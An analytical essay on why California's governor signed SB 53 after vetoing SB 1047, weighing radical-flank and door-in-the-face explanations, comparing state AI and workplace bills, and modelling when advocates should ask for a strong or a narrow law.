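SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by making it look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a more radical group changes how people treat the moderates in the same movement. The effect can also hurt the moderates if people come to see the whole movement as extreme.

Herbert Haines studied the effect in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984). He found that outside donations to moderate civil rights organisations rose during the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. As is usual with historical evidence, other events of the decade could also have led donors to give more.

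Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, on animal rights and climate change, for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group that used tactics such as destroying property. A more radical agenda alone did not have this effect. SB 1047's supporters demanded more than SB 53's but used ordinary tactics, such as hearings, letters and lobbying, so these experiments offer little support for the idea that SB 1047 made SB 53 easier to accept.

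The two bills also came from largely the same people, which makes the sequence closer to what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, and about 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for a two-year volunteering commitment, which everyone refused, and then asked about the zoo, 50% agreed. An effect of that size is unlikely in Newsom's case, because he had a year and a professional staff, while the students had seconds to respond to what looked like a concession.

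The political cases are more consistent than the experiments with the idea that a strong bill makes a weaker one seem moderate. In California, Newsom vetoed a broad workplace bill, SB 7, and then signed a narrower one. He also signed the weaker of two chatbot bills on the day he vetoed the stronger one, which had different backers. New York's legislators started with a strong bill and kept some provisions stricter than California's. But bargaining could explain all of these outcomes, even if no bill came to seem more moderate. New York's legislators had already passed a bill they could bargain with, and Newsom told the unions what to cut in his SB 7 veto message.

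### The explanations against the cases

In the table, "fits" means the explanation predicts the outcome, and "against" means it predicts a different outcome. The last row adds an explanation drawn from Newsom's vetoes, the breadth of the bill.

| Explanation | SB 7, vetoed 2025 | SB 947, signed 2026 | SB 1119, signed 2026 | New York's amendments | Illinois's audit mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
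| Weaker duties and no new liability | Against: small fines, no right to sue | Fits | Against: audits and a right to sue | Fits | Against |
| Governor's expert panel | Fits, weakly | Against | Against | Indirect, through SB 53's text | Indirect, through SB 53's text |
| Divided industry | Fits | Against | Unclear | Fits | Unclear |
| Match with existing practice | Fits | Against | Against | Mostly fits | Against |
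| No federal law | Against | Fits | Fits | Cannot explain the cuts | Fits |
| Stronger evidence of risk | Against | Unclear | Partly fits | Cannot explain the cuts | Unclear |
| Stronger bill came first | No test | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Narrower scope | Fits | Fits | Partly fits | Fits | Unclear |

Narrower scope fits these cases well as an explanation, but it is less convincing for SB 1047, which would have covered only a handful of developers. Having a stronger bill first also fits well, but the selection of cases favours that explanation. The California laws in the table all had supporters who came back after a veto and won, and a vetoed bill that nobody revived would not appear there. New York and Illinois also had different governors, so their decisions are little evidence of what Newsom would accept.

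Several factors together most plausibly explain why Newsom signed SB 53. The panel gave him a reason to act, and the September amendments left duties that the largest companies could accept because they already performed most of them. Those companies put up little resistance, so he had less to lose by signing. If this explanation is right, advocates in another state could not expect the same result from copying the bill's text alone.

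### Winnable and worth winning

A demand can be easy to win because it changes very little. CalCompute stayed in both bills, but neither funded it. Mithani reports that a 2025 bill to protect households from the cost of powering data centres became law only after lobbying had reduced it to a study.

A law can still be delayed after the governor signs it. In 2024 Newsom signed the AI Transparency Act, which requires tools for detecting AI-generated content. A year later, before the law had taken effect, he signed a bill delaying it. Latham & Watkins quotes his view that the law presented "implementation challenges".

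To get a signature, the unions narrowed their bill, while the AI safety groups gave up their bill's central prohibition. SB 947 dropped SB 7's provisions on hiring, contractors and advance notice but kept its central idea, that software alone should not fire anyone. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) said SB 947 still made California perhaps the most restrictive state on employers' use of AI for such decisions. SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold but dropped the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, the duty that would most directly have stopped a release.

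SB 53 still has value, since a company must now follow its published plan. But advocates should ask not only whether they can win a demand, but also what it would make a company do differently. They should also be slow to call a demand impossible, because a requirement for independent audits was dropped from SB 53 in September 2025 and was law in Illinois ten months later.

### A strong ask or a narrow one

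Suppose, for illustration, that advocates can ask for a strong law with a 20% chance of passing or a narrow one with an 80% chance. If the narrow law would produce 10 units of benefit, asking for it produces 8 on average. The strong law would have to produce 40 units to match that, because 20% of 40 is also 8. Asking for the strong law is therefore better only if it would produce more than four times the benefit of the narrow one.

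Someone could easily believe in a ratio above four if they think SB 1047 would have prevented disasters that SB 53 only documents. They would probably put it lower if they think regulation works mainly through publicity and fear of embarrassment.

But the first vote rarely settles the issue. The next table shows how the break-even ratio changes under different assumptions about what happens afterward. The probabilities are invented, and the table treats a later law as equal in value to an immediate one.

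| What happens after the first attempt | How many times as valuable the strong law must be |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| A narrow law leads to the strong one 10% of the time | 6 |
| A narrow law leads to the strong one 25% of the time | No ratio is high enough |
| Without a narrow law, the strong one has a 20% chance later; a narrow law removes that chance | 2.5 |
| A failed strong bill leads to a narrow law half the time | 2 |

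In the third row, asking for the narrow law gives a 20% chance (25% of 80%) of eventually getting the strong one. Asking for the strong law directly gives the same chance, but advocates who ask for the narrow law usually have it in the meantime, so the narrow ask is always better in this case.

In the fourth row, legislators pass a narrow law, feel they have dealt with AI and move on. A disaster that might have led to a strong law then leads to no new law. Because passing the narrow law removes that chance, the strong ask is better at a ratio of only 2.5.

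The last row resembles what happened with SB 1047. If a defeat often leads to a narrow law, advocates lose less by asking for more at first. But after the defeat they still need a legislator willing to author another bill and a governor who wants one, neither of which they can arrange in advance.

California's chatbot laws are an example of a narrow law followed by a stronger one, and New York is an example of a narrow law in one state helping to displace a stronger bill in another. One example of each proves that both can happen but not how often. The frequency matters a great deal, because a change from 10% to 25% in the second and third rows of the table turns a close decision into an obvious one.

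### Three views of the choice

Supporters of incremental transparency argue that governments cannot write good safety standards for a technology they know mainly through its developers. Disclosure, they say, gives governments information, creates an office to receive it and accustoms companies to legal oversight. Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) suggested that SB 53 might inspire other states and put pressure on Congress. The chatbot laws are the best evidence for this view, since the first, SB 243, lasted less than a year before legislators strengthened it. But parents, lawsuits and a very large settlement also added to the pressure for stronger rules, and SB 1119 might have passed even without SB 243.

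Others think narrow laws displace real safeguards. The child safety groups that abandoned SB 243 acted as if a weak law were worse than none, or at least not worth supporting when a better bill was available. Another argument for this view comes from Newsom's message on SB 53, in which he asked legislators to align California's rules with any federal standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill". A federal law could meet that test by matching SB 53, so a modest state law might set a low target for the whole country. The usual reply is that SB 1047, the stronger bill, was not available because Newsom had just vetoed it. That reply holds for the year after a veto but weakens as the politics change, and by late 2026 Newsom was asking for shutdown powers himself.

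A third group thinks neither bill was warranted. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some critics argue state laws slow American companies during a race with China. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 outright. CalChamber and its allies formally sought amendments, but parts of their September 2025 letter support the broader case against the bills. They argued that existing law already protected employees who report unsafe or illegal conduct, and that regularly sending the state summaries of dangerous capabilities could "unintentionally make us less safe" if criminals or foreign governments obtained them.

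The worry about leaks is reasonable, and SB 53 partly addresses it by keeping the summaries confidential and limiting who may see them. The argument from existing law is weaker because, as the Working Group pointed out, a dangerous breach of a company's own policy may be legal. The point about China depends on how much the law slows anyone down, and SB 53 requires little that the leading companies were not already doing. If these critics are right that AI safety laws do more harm than good, a high chance of passage counts against a bill, and so does the chance that a narrow law will lead to a stronger one, as incrementalists hope.
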